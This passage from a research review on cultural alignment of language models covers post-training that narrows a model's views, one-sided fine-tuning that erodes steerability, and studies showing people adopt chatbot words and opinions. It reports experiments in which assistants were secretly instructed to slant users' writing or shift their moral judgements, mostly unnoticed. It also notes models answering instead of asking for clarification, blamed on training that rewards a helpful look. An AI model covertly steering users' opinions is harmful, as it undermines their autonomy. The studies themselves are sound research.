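| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 45% |
| 10 | 92% | 83% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The second column of percentages shows that training can reverse the original majority as well as enlarge it. This doesn't require a strong preference among the raters. In the usual method of calculating rewards, a gap of 0.2 means that about 55% of raters prefer one answer and 45% the other. If the model had started at 50/50, β = 1 would have reproduced the raters' split exactly, and higher values would have made the model more one-sided than the raters.

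The formula describes an ideal end point, which real training may not reach. It also doesn't predict which view will prevail, since that depends on the raters and the starting model. This fits the earlier finding by Borah and colleagues that post-training made some models favour personal preferences and others favour custom.

### Training a model to take one side

A model that has come to express only one view by default could still be useful if it adopted another on request. Dierking and colleagues call this ability steerability, and they tested whether models keep it after training that favours only one side. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two actions representing opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism.

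For each of six such values, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4), one towards each end. They held all questions about work and family, and a third of the others, out of training to test whether the effects spread to new subjects. They also repeated the experiment with RLHF on Llama and with a related method, direct preference optimisation, on GPT-4.1 mini.

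The models lost their default early in fine-tuning. They began choosing the favoured side on nearly all the questions they hadn't been trained on, including those about work and family. They leaned the same way when they wrote answers in their own words.

The models also became less steerable. At first, they could follow either side when the prompt described that side and told them to answer as it would. As training continued, they increasingly gave the favoured side's answer regardless of which side the prompt requested. With RLHF and direct preference optimisation, steerability fell further when β was higher.

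The researchers tested whether the models could still identify the other side's answer but were refusing to give it. They showed each model the same two actions with a description of one side, and asked which action matched. Performance on this test declined at about the same rate as steerability. On most questions where steering failed, the model had also stopped recognising the right answer, and refusal accounted for only a small share of the failures.

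The models may have stopped understanding the other side, or they may have formed a habit of picking one kind of action whenever they saw two. Such a habit would distort both tests, because both present the same pair of actions. It would explain why steerability declined later in written answers than in multiple-choice ones, and why some models that no longer chose the other side's option could still argue for it. But written answers also got worse with more training, so a multiple-choice habit can't explain everything.

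The damage was largely reversible. The researchers took the fully trained Llama models, whose steerability was near zero, and trained them a little more on matching actions to descriptions of both sides. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their default. This quick recovery suggests that the models had retained much of the underlying knowledge. The researchers caution that the two tests use similar wording, so the models may partly have learned to handle that kind of prompt.

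Dierking and colleagues made the training one-sided to isolate its effect. They don't present the results as a description of deployed chatbots, which companies train on many subjects and values at once. GPT-5.4's answers still moved towards the survey results when Wedgwood and colleagues asked for predictions, so at least one released model has kept some ability to represent other views. The one-sided training experiment shows that developers can't judge steerability from a model's default answers alone.

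### Keeping more than one view in the default

Weaker training would preserve more views but also more bad answers. Dierking and colleagues propose a method called stance-distribution matching, in which developers choose how often each view should appear. For advice about whether to take a distant job, they might aim for 60% of answers to favour going and 40% to favour staying. Training then maximises reward as usual, with an added penalty when the model's mix of views departs from that target.

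In theory, the penalty changes only how often each view appears. Among the answers that advise staying, the model still favours the ones with the highest reward. The new share of a view *s* is:

share(*s*) ∝ ordinary(*s*)^(1 − α) × target(*s*)^α

Ordinary(*s*) is the share that RLHF would produce without the penalty, and α runs from 0 (no penalty) to 1 (an exact match with the target). If the ordinary split is 99.8/0.2, as in the example above, and the target is 60/40, then α = 0.5 still gives a split of 97/3, so a moderate penalty has little effect when the pressure is this strong. With α = 0.9, the split is 73/27. If developers kept that penalty and raised β without limit, the larger share would never exceed 75%.

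In practice, one language model judges which prompts involve a given value, and another places each answer on a scale between the two sides. The method compares the target with the mix of answers across all these prompts, because estimating the mix for each prompt would require too many answers. A model could therefore meet the target by always advising people to go when the question is about jobs and to stay when it is about illness.

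The researchers have run only preliminary tests of the method, on two combinations of values with one small model. The model became one-sided on the value the training rewarded, while its mix of views on the other value moved closer to the target. They haven't yet tested whether the method preserves steerability. The method also leaves developers to decide what the mix should be. A user who gets only one answer may not realise that the model would have advised the next person differently.

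### Fewer views or more usable answers?

Some evidence suggests that post-training increases variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that variety is of little use if most answers are unusable, since random text is as varied as possible. They gave Llama models 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts, and measured variety with a metric that credits only good answers. For programs, this meant code that ran without errors and behaved differently from the model's other programs.

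On this measure, models trained on preferences scored higher than both base models and models that had only learned from examples, but they often looked less varied on measures that ignored quality. Both can be true. Suppose a base model and a post-trained model each write 100 programs. The base model produces 20 that work, of which 18 do different things. The post-trained model produces 90 that work, of which 40 do different things. The post-trained model's working programs are more alike, but they give a user 40 distinct ones to choose from instead of 18.

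Shypula and colleagues found that working programs from preference-trained models were less varied, but that these models produced so many more working programs that the total variety was greater.

A count of usable answers doesn't show whether a point of view has disappeared. A post-trained model might write 40 different, well-written replies to the woman with the job offer that all advise her to go. A base model might sometimes advise her to stay but write most of its answers badly. Dierking and colleagues would record a collapse in the post-trained model's default, while Shypula and colleagues' measure would show a gain. Neither study tested the other's measure on the same models, and the programs and stories weren't about cultural norms. Developers who want a chatbot to serve people with different customs would need to check both the quality of its answers and the range of views they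 express.

### Rules that depend on steerability

Developers also publish rules about how their models should handle different points of view. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command that determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model should respect this order even if not everyone would endorse the outcome, and gives respect for "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" as a reason.

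*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the spec's rules, two of which bear on culture. A model should assume an objective point of view and present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Both are user-level rules, which are defaults that a user can change.

A model can answer objectively when someone asks what Indonesians usually do with a wrapped present. Objectivity helps less when a guest asks whether to open one and doesn't say where the party is, because there is no neutral custom to recommend.

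A rule that lets users choose the perspective also works only if the model can follow their choice. Under these rules, a woman who asks for advice that puts her family first should get it, but the models given one-sided training in Dierking and colleagues' experiment would often have told her to take the job anyway.

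## What improves cultural understanding other than scale?

Naming a country in the prompt or writing in the local language can help, but both rely on what the model already knows. Developers can also train a model on local people's judgements, look up customs for a task, have the model list the relevant norms before it answers, or teach it to ask questions. Most of these methods raise scores, but training on survey answers does so partly by making the model's answers more alike.

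### Judgements from local people

People often notice unwritten customs when they move abroad. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked Chinese, Arab and Japanese students with experience of another culture to look for social media posts about culture shock and write questions inspired by them. These and questions from existing datasets came to 3,490, on subjects from proverbs to social norms. Native speakers then rated 31,700 answers, most written by nine language models, for how well they fitted local expectations.

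The researchers also tested how easily such knowledge can be found online. Chinese speakers could immediately answer 96% of the questions about social norms, but the best page among Google's top ten results averaged only 2.69 out of 10. On questions about language, such as proverbs and slang, the speakers knew only 56% of the answers, while Google's best pages averaged 6.53.

Guo and colleagues trained four small models to prefer the highest-rated answer to each question over the lowest-rated one. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to 150 new questions per culture by comparing them with human references.

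| Score out of 10, before → after | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

This training beat general-purpose preference data in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and culture. For Arabic, it did so in three of four models, using at most 644 pairs of answers, while each general set had about 2,000. The Chinese sets were closer in size.

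Guo and colleagues conclude that models with more initial knowledge benefit more from ratings, but the table only partly supports this. Mistral started lowest and gained least for all three cultures, while Llama started second lowest and gained most. A model may need some minimum of knowledge before ratings help, but four models are too few to show how much.

Ratings mainly teach a model which kinds of answer people prefer, so they are a poor way to teach it new facts. Training on more text in the local language can help much more. The Swallow models are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral further trained on Japanese text. This training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on Japanese culture from 2.63 to 5.69, and adding the local ratings raised it to 6.01, slightly above the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama (5.82). Some of that gain may come from the model writing better Japanese.

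Someone still has to collect text about undocumented customs. For *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked people in nine countries about food, clothing and festivals. This added about 200 items on each subject that their searches of Wikidata and a language model had missed. They used the collection to check which countries models mention, but haven't trained a model on it.

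### Looking up knowledge for a task

The "OK" hand sign is friendly in the United States and rude in Turkey, so a model trained on both countries' customs at once may learn conflicting answers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, designed a system called CultureManager to keep such knowledge separate. It works as follows:

1. A developer names a task, such as spotting threats in online comments, lists the cultures involved and supplies some unlabelled examples.
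2. GPT-4o writes search queries for each culture, some about the task and others about the culture in general.
3. A search agent finds web pages and summarises them.
4. GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled training examples in the format of the task, about 1,000 per culture.
5. The developer trains an adapter for each culture. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay the same.
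6. When a new text arrives, the model guesses which culture it comes from, and the system switches on that culture's adapter. If none fits, it uses the original model.

The guess was right more than 95% of the time on most tasks. The researchers tested the system on hate speech and offensive language in Arabic, and on racism and threats in Bengali. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

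| Average F1 score | Arabic, 8B | Arabic, 70B | Bengali, 8B | Bengali, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 31.0 | 65.1 | 48.2 | 33.0 |
| With instructions on considering culture | 56.3 | 67.2 | 49.3 | 18.2 |
| With CultureManager | 57.2 | 67.6 | 51.5 | 50.7 |

In Arabic, instructions in the prompt worked almost as well as the whole CultureManager system. In Bengali, the 70-billion-parameter model did much worse than the smaller one without CultureManager, but the two scored nearly the same with it. A larger model therefore didn't always do better, although size wasn't the only difference, since the larger model came from a later version of Llama. Its low score also doesn't show that it knew less about Bengali culture. Only 48 of 999 comments in one test were racist, and only 70 of 999 in the other were threats, so a model that raises many false alarms can get a low score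 even if it understands the comments.

Detecting threats is also very different from giving advice about manners. On CulturalBench, which includes questions about etiquette, the system did raise a small Qwen model's score from 36 to 53 for China and from 38 to 61 for South Korea. But nobody checked the training examples that GPT-4o wrote. One, based on a search about traditional Chinese values, says that rural parents commonly put their sons' education first. A model trained on many such examples could learn to apply stereotypes to individuals.

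### Listing the norms first

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate model to supply it with the norms that apply. If someone asks for advice about sunscreen, for example, the separate model may add local expectations about clothing. Its training data covered 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. For many of the norms, the data included one scene in which a person had yet to act, one in which they followed the norm and one in which they broke it. The aim was to train the model to recognise a norm whether or not anyone was following it.

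The table shows how a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did on 483 cultural questions with different kinds of help. One column gives the share of replies that included at least one norm from the answer key. The other gives the share of claims about norms in each reply that matched the key, averaged across replies.

| Help given to the answering model | Replies with an expected norm | Claims that matched |
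|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Its own general reasoning | 57.6% | 37.7% |
| Norms listed by the same 4B model | 75.4% | 47.3% |
| Norms listed by an untrained 9B model | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Norms listed by the trained 9B model | 76.8% | 53.2% |
| Norms listed by Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3% | 49.4% |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on the special training. The same small model did far better when it listed the relevant norms before answering, so it had evidently learned many norms that didn't appear in its ordinary replies. Training mainly made the lists more accurate. Even that advantage is uncertain, because human raters who checked 50 of the scenarios scored a 9B model without the special training about as highly when its prompt included three examples.

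The trained model helped all 14 answering models in the test, and it helped the smallest ones most. But mentioning more norms doesn't necessarily make advice better. For example, someone who asks about sunscreen may not want to hear what to wear. The researchers acknowledge that they measured agreement with an answer key rather than benefit to users.

### Training on survey answers

Many researchers train models on survey responses from the countries the models are meant to represent. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a respondent from one of 14 countries, with details such as age, education and social class. The researchers measured how closely each model's answers matched the real respondents' and how much its answers differed between people from different countries. On questions with an ordered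 scale, answers close to the respondent's earned partial credit.

Training made every model match people more closely, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But it also shrank the differences between countries in the models' answers. The difference was 37.9 for people and between 17.5 and 31.2 for the original models, but below 11 for every trained model. Most of the trained models chose fewer than 1.5 different options per question on average, compared with 3.6 for people.

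Both changes can happen at once because the safest guess is often the same answer for everyone. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 55% in another say yes to a question, and nothing in their descriptions indicates who will say no.

| Model's strategy | Answers that match the person's | Answers that differ between the two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes at random, in each country's true proportion | 54% | 48% |
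| Always say yes | 62.5% | 0% |

Guessing in the true proportions gives a better picture of both countries, but always saying yes matches more individuals. Training that rewards matching individuals therefore encourages a model to ignore minorities.

But the models didn't always settle on the majority's answer. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 54% of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. *Aligned but Flattened* explains this as the models falling back on a middle option that earns partial credit from most people. That can't be the whole explanation, because always choosing "trust somewhat" would have scored higher.

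Some of the lost variety may have been error, since the original models' answers could differ between countries for the wrong reasons. The study also trained models on only 20 people per country and didn't test preference-based methods. Even so, it shows why developers need to measure variety as well as accuracy, or set a target for variety, as stance-distribution matching does.

Training can also move errors from one group to another. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports an attempt to improve Bielik, a Polish model, by training it on survey answers from the five groups it represented worst. Its error on a question about the importance of God fell by 16.8%, but its worst results shifted from older Americans to older Chinese people.

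### Do models built in a country represent it better?

Some governments hope to avoid these problems by building their own models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, suggests that a locally developed or heavily customised model could respect local taboos and customs. To test such hopes, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, gave models multiple-choice questions in six languages from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams.

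| Language of the test | National or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2 72B | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| French | Mistral 123B | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 8B | 61.4% | 95.1% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3 8B | 45.8% | 72.7% |

The comparison puts the Nordic and Thai models at a disadvantage because they are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. But both were adapted from Llama 3 8B, and both scored slightly lower than the original on their own region's test. HyperClovaX is better evidence for local development, since it beat the large French and Chinese models in Korean by at least 14 points. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. More recently, *XL-SafetyBench* found that most country-specific models scored below 15% on a test of cultural awareness, and several scored zero.

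Chinese models have done well on Chinese norms, but not always because they are Chinese. In Guo and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 72B scored 9.06 out of 10 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 9.03, compared with 8.72 for GPT-4o. But on Japanese norms, DeepSeek beat GPT-4o by a wider margin (8.90 against 7.73), while Qwen fell well behind both. Only Qwen's results suggest an advantage specific to Chinese norms, and the test had just 30 questions per culture.

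Evidence about values is mixed too. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that American and Chinese models reflected the values of the countries where they were built, and that changing the language of the prompt generally had no significant effect. But when *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* compared American, Polish and Chinese models on the question about God, the Chinese model did worst at representing Chinese people. That model was also by far the smallest of the three, and the study used Slovak respondents in place of Polish ones. A model's country of origin is therefore a weak guide to how well it knows that country. The amount of good local text and the general strength of the model probably matter more.

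### Noticing that a custom may differ

No dataset can cover every community, so *Meta-Cultural Competence* argues that a system should be able to cope with a culture it doesn't know. It should recognise that customs may differ between cultures, state its assumptions and ask for the information it needs.

Suppose a user asks which side of the road people drive on. Nearly two thirds of countries drive on the right, so the model should be uncertain until it learns which country the user means. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

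*H* = −Σ *p* × log₂(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability of each answer. The entropy is about 0.92 when the country is unknown and zero once it is known. A model can have the right pattern of uncertainty without knowing each country's rule.

As a demonstration, the researchers put 25 questions to Llama 3.1 8B with and without the names of five countries. Naming the country made the model more certain on only 24% of questions about Iran and 48% of those about India and the United States. The test was small, but it suggests that the model often failed to detect when an answer depended on the country.

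Even a model that recognises an ambiguity may not mention it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 trivia questions, some of which had different answers in different places or years. When asked directly about ambiguity, most models identified a majority of the ambiguous questions. When told only to answer, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time, and less often when the prompt included relevant web text. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards models for answers that look helpful.

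Training could instead reward good clarifying questions. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that simulates conversations with users and scores each possible question by whether it leads to a correct final answer. A model can then learn to ask only when it needs to. This matters because most of the models in Su and Cardie's test were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones. If they had asked for clarification whenever they suspected an ambiguity, they would have interrupted many users unnecessarily.

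A model that can ask clarifying questions still needs cultural knowledge. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes a model that knows only one possible answer from one that knows several. For example, a model that has only learned that people open presents as soon as they receive them has no reason to ask where the party is, because it doesn't know that the custom varies by place.

Users may not be able to help either, because many people can't list their own norms. They can often answer a specific question, though, as the Chinese speakers did in *CARE*. A model would probably learn more by asking whether guests usually wait for the host to start eating than by asking someone to describe their table manners. Questions about religion or family background can be intrusive, so it may be better to ask about the occasion.

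Users in the recipe experiment could answer questions about their own breakfasts, but a visitor to Tehran whose taxi driver refuses payment can't tell a chatbot what the refusal means. If the model can't explain it either, the most useful response is to warn that the refusal may be a courtesy and suggest asking a local.

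## Do people take on the habits of the models they use?

There is good evidence that people copy models' words, and some evidence that slanted models shift their users' opinions, at least briefly, but researchers have hardly begun to test whether models change norms. Copying a word, such as calling every cup a "mug", doesn't by itself change a norm. Models would affect norms only if people also took on a way of writing, an opinion or a belief about what others approve of. Even then, a society's norms would change only once many people had made the same shift and expected it of one another.

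### Measuring the rise of "delve"

Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, most famously "delve". Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, measured this by having models revise texts that people had written, with instructions such as "Please polish this text". For each word, they compared the share of revised documents that contained it (*p*ₘ) with the share of originals that did (*p*ₕ):

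score = ln[*p*ₘ / (1 − *p*ₘ)] − ln[*p*ₕ / (1 − *p*ₕ)]

A score of zero means that revision did not change how often the word appeared. "Delve" scored highest, at more than 4, so revision multiplied its odds of appearing by more than 50.

When "delve" appears in an article, ChatGPT may have written it, so conversation is better evidence of what people have picked up. The researchers therefore studied podcasts. They trained a classifier to identify spontaneous speech, using the judgements of people who had listened for hesitations, repetitions and filler words. The classifier was right about 90% of the time, and the researchers kept only the episodes it rated as spontaneous. The 2026 version of the study covers 824,634 episodes in English, totalling 737,083 hours.

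People might have started saying "delve" more often without ChatGPT. To allow for this, the researchers used a synthetic control, a method that estimates what would have happened if an event had not taken place:

1. They calculated the share of episodes each month that contained "delve".
2. They looked for comparison words that the models neither overused nor underused. They left out the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because a synonym might lose ground as "delve" gains it.
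3. They chose the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar path over the six years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.
4. They found the weighted average of these words that best matched the earlier path of "delve". No weight could be negative, and the weights had to add up to 1.
5. They continued this average past the release date to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT.

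Suppose a word appeared in 1.0% of episodes in 2020 and 1.2% in 2022. One comparison word rose from 0.6% to 1.0%, and another stayed at 1.4%. The average of the two comparison words matches the first word in both years. If the comparison words later appear in 1.2% and 1.4% of episodes, the first word's expected level is their average, 1.3%. If it appears in 1.87% of episodes, it is 44% above that level.

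The researchers found that the use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts rose by an estimated 22% to 63%. They then repeated the analysis for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. None departed from its predicted trend as sharply as "delve" did.

| Use of "delve" compared with its expected level | 13–18 months after release | Last six months of data |
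|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sports | −7% | – |
| Sample of all subjects | +9% | −35% |

The rise of "delve" was mostly limited to subjects whose speakers were likely to encounter ChatGPT early. Other words also became more common. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 increased in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and only two clearly declined. Some of the increases have lasted, including those for "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase".

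Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, counted AI-associated words in 22 million words of unscripted talk from science and technology podcasts. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words but remained rare, since a million words is roughly 100 hours of conversation. With only a few dozen uses in each period, the researchers couldn't rule out chance for that word alone. The 20 AI-associated words found in the data became moderately more common overall, while synonyms such as "explore" hardly changed as a group. However, "realm" and "crucial" became significantly less common.

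### Fashion, edited text and avoidance

Words become more or less common for many reasons. In Yakura and colleagues' data, "pandemic" declined after 2022 and "gpu", a type of computer chip, became more common, and neither change had anything to do with ChatGPT's style. ChatGPT might also have picked up words that were already becoming popular. To test this, the researchers repeated their analysis for 28 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had come out then. On average, use of the words it would later overuse did not accelerate in the same way at those dates. This is good evidence against an existing trend, though it can't rule out another cause around the time of the release.

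*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words typical of AI became more common in news writing, while matched comparison words did not. A podcast host who has never used a chatbot could therefore still pick up a word that came from a model, such as "meticulous", by reading the news.

Some hosts may also read out text that a model wrote. The classifier judged each episode by about 12 minutes from the middle, but the transcripts cover whole episodes. A host who read an introduction written by ChatGPT and then chatted freely could add a "delve" to the count without having adopted the word. The researchers could check this by leaving out the first few minutes of every episode.

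The timing of the decline in "delve" suggests that speakers deliberately avoided the word, at least at first. Its use peaked around mid-2024, as more people came to see it as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o as the free version of ChatGPT. When GPT-4o revised research abstracts, it still multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 40, so people began to drop the word while a leading model still heavily overused it. Fashion and edited text don't easily explain why its use fell below the expected level. But nobody asked the speakers why they had stopped, and later models' reduced use of the word may have contributed.

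### Copying a chatbot's words in an experiment

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing which words people see. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In each of 12 rounds, the chatbot described one of six pictures, and the player picked it out and then described it aloud. The researchers chose nine pairs of synonyms for each player, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair", and had the chatbot use only one word from each pair.

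The players then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles. After that, they described new pictures for an imagined future player, with no chatbot present.

| | Used the chatbot's word | Used the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| During the game | 61% | 17% |
| Describing new pictures afterwards | 58% | 23% |

When the players later had to choose between the two words for a picture, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 players had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary.

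This is convincing evidence that a short exchange can change which words people use without their noticing. The effect was about as large as in studies of people talking to one another, so the chatbot seems to have influenced players no more than a person would have. The test came only minutes after the game, so the effect may not last. Some players may have kept the chatbot's words because they had worked in the game and the imagined listener would be playing it too.

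### Does an assistant make Indian writers sound American?

A style of writing is closer to a norm than a single word is. An email to a manager, for example, follows unwritten rules about how much to explain and how deferential to be. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write such an email in English, asking for two weeks' leave, and also write about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday. As they typed, 65 of the 118 participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

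To measure similarity, the researchers used another model to turn each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is:

similarity = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / √(Σ *a*ᵢ² × Σ *b*ᵢ²)

The similarity score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean the texts are more alike. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

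Texts also became more alike within each country, so part of the increase came from everyone using the same assistant. To find out which group's writing had shifted more, the researchers compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who didn't. Suggestions brought Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American ones, and American texts 0.12 closer to unaided Indian ones. Both effects are small, and the statistical tests overstate their certainty because they treat every pair of texts as independent, although each text appears in dozens of pairs.

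The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess each writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them. For the leave emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60.0%, barely better than always guessing "Indian" (55%). The researchers didn't analyse which features of the emails the suggestions had changed, so it's unclear whether Indian writers became less deferential.

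In the texts about food and festivals, one Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but ended with family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any holiday. Indian writers' vocabulary also became more varied with suggestions, reaching the American level, while the Americans' vocabulary stayed the same.

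Suggestions had less effect on what people chose to write about. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas was almost the same with suggestions (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24). Its first suggestion for food was always pizza or sushi. Three Indians chose sushi with suggestions and none did without, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

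### Who saved more time?

With the suggestions, the average time per text fell by 35% for Indians (from 278 to 180 seconds) and by 30% for Americans (from 232 to 161 seconds), and the difference between these savings wasn't statistically significant. The time savings therefore don't support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that Americans benefited more from the suggestions.

The researchers base their conclusion on speed per accepted suggestion, which was higher for Americans. But this measure divides a writer's overall speed, including their own typing, by the number of suggestions they accepted. Someone who writes 0.4 words per second would score 0.2 if they accepted two suggestions, but only 0.1 if they accepted four. Indians accepted more suggestions, so they would tend to score lower even if each suggestion had helped them just as much. It is fairer to say that the two groups saved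 similar amounts of time, but GPT-4o wrote more of the Indians' texts (53%, against 42% for Americans).

The study also can't show whether the writers' own style changed, because when a model supplies half of a text, the text can become more American even if the person's style stays the same. To find out whether people had adopted the style, researchers would have to take the suggestions away and ask them to write again. But if most leave requests began to sound American, a manager in India who reads dozens of them might come to expect that style, regardless of who supplied the phrasing.

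### Slanted assistants and their users' opinions

An assistant can also change people's views on the topic they are writing about. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

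In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants whose assistant had favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions the other way by a similar amount. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed called its suggestions unbalanced.

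In March 2026, members of the team published a larger study of more than 2,500 people, covering topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than people who did not.

The shift also appeared among people who had accepted none of the suggestions. This group probably disagreed with the assistant most, which makes their shift more surprising. Jakesch and colleagues had considered that people might adopt an opinion because they had just written it, but the newer result suggests that reading it can be enough.

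Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that people's attitudes shifted even when the team warned them of the bias before or after the task. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people rated a model as less persuasive in conversation when researchers had presented it as politically biased. People may find it easier to resist a model that argues with them than one that suggests phrases as they write.

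In both writing studies, researchers instructed the model to show a strong slant. Ordinary chatbots have no such instructions, but post-training can still give them one-sided defaults that nobody intended.

### Judging how wrong an act is

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's opinions about breaches of norms. In the experiment, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. For four other acts, they instead talked with another chatbot about unrelated topics.

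| Average rating of immorality | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Unrelated conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The changes lasted at least two weeks, which makes them more notable than changes measured straight after a task. But the chatbot always argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. Very high and very low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, even without persuasion. The comparison acts don't fully control for this, because they included both high and low ratings, whose movements would cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a better test would have the chatbot sometimes argue for a more extreme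 rating.

The participants changed their minds less about punishment. How severely they wanted to punish the offender shifted modestly overall, and the shift had disappeared two weeks later. Sanctions help keep norms in place, so a person who thinks an act is slightly less wrong but would punish it as before may do little to weaken the norm.

### What people think others approve of

None of these experiments measured what people think others do and expect, which is central to Bicchieri's account of norms. A chatbot could change someone's behaviour by giving them a false picture of other people's views, without changing their own opinion.

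Few studies have tested whether people take on the habits of the models they use. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot in which 29 people each discussed a children's charity with five AI agents that encouraged donations. The agents' profiles matched the age, gender, ethnicity and occupation of some participants but not others. Before and after the chat, participants chose how much of their payment for taking part to donate, up to $5.

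| | Agents like the participant | Agents unlike the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Average donation before | $0.23 | $0.16 |
| Average donation after | $1.04 | $0.38 |
| Share who increased their donation | 62% | 25% |

People whose agents resembled them also rated donating as more common in the group and more approved of by it, and reported feeling more pressure. One participant said of the other group members, which were computer programs, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

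The pilot suggests that being in a group with AI agents can make people feel a social expectation, but the evidence is weak. No comparison group read the same arguments without the agents, so some people may have given more because the arguments were good. The norms were also those of the chat group, and Feng and colleagues didn't test whether participants changed their beliefs about how much their neighbours or co-workers give.

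*Tailored to you* (2026) measured attitudes to chatbots themselves over a longer period. After the study, participants found it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots and to share intimate information with them. The increases ranged from 0.17 points for advice to 0.74 for intimate information. This comes close to a changed norm, because the questions were about what is acceptable for people in general. But participants gave their own views, not what they thought others would accept, and other events during the study could have contributed to the change. More personal treatment didn't always increase acceptance, since participants in the group with a memory feature were less accepting of seeking advice or care afterwards than the control group.

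### From individual habits to a society's norms

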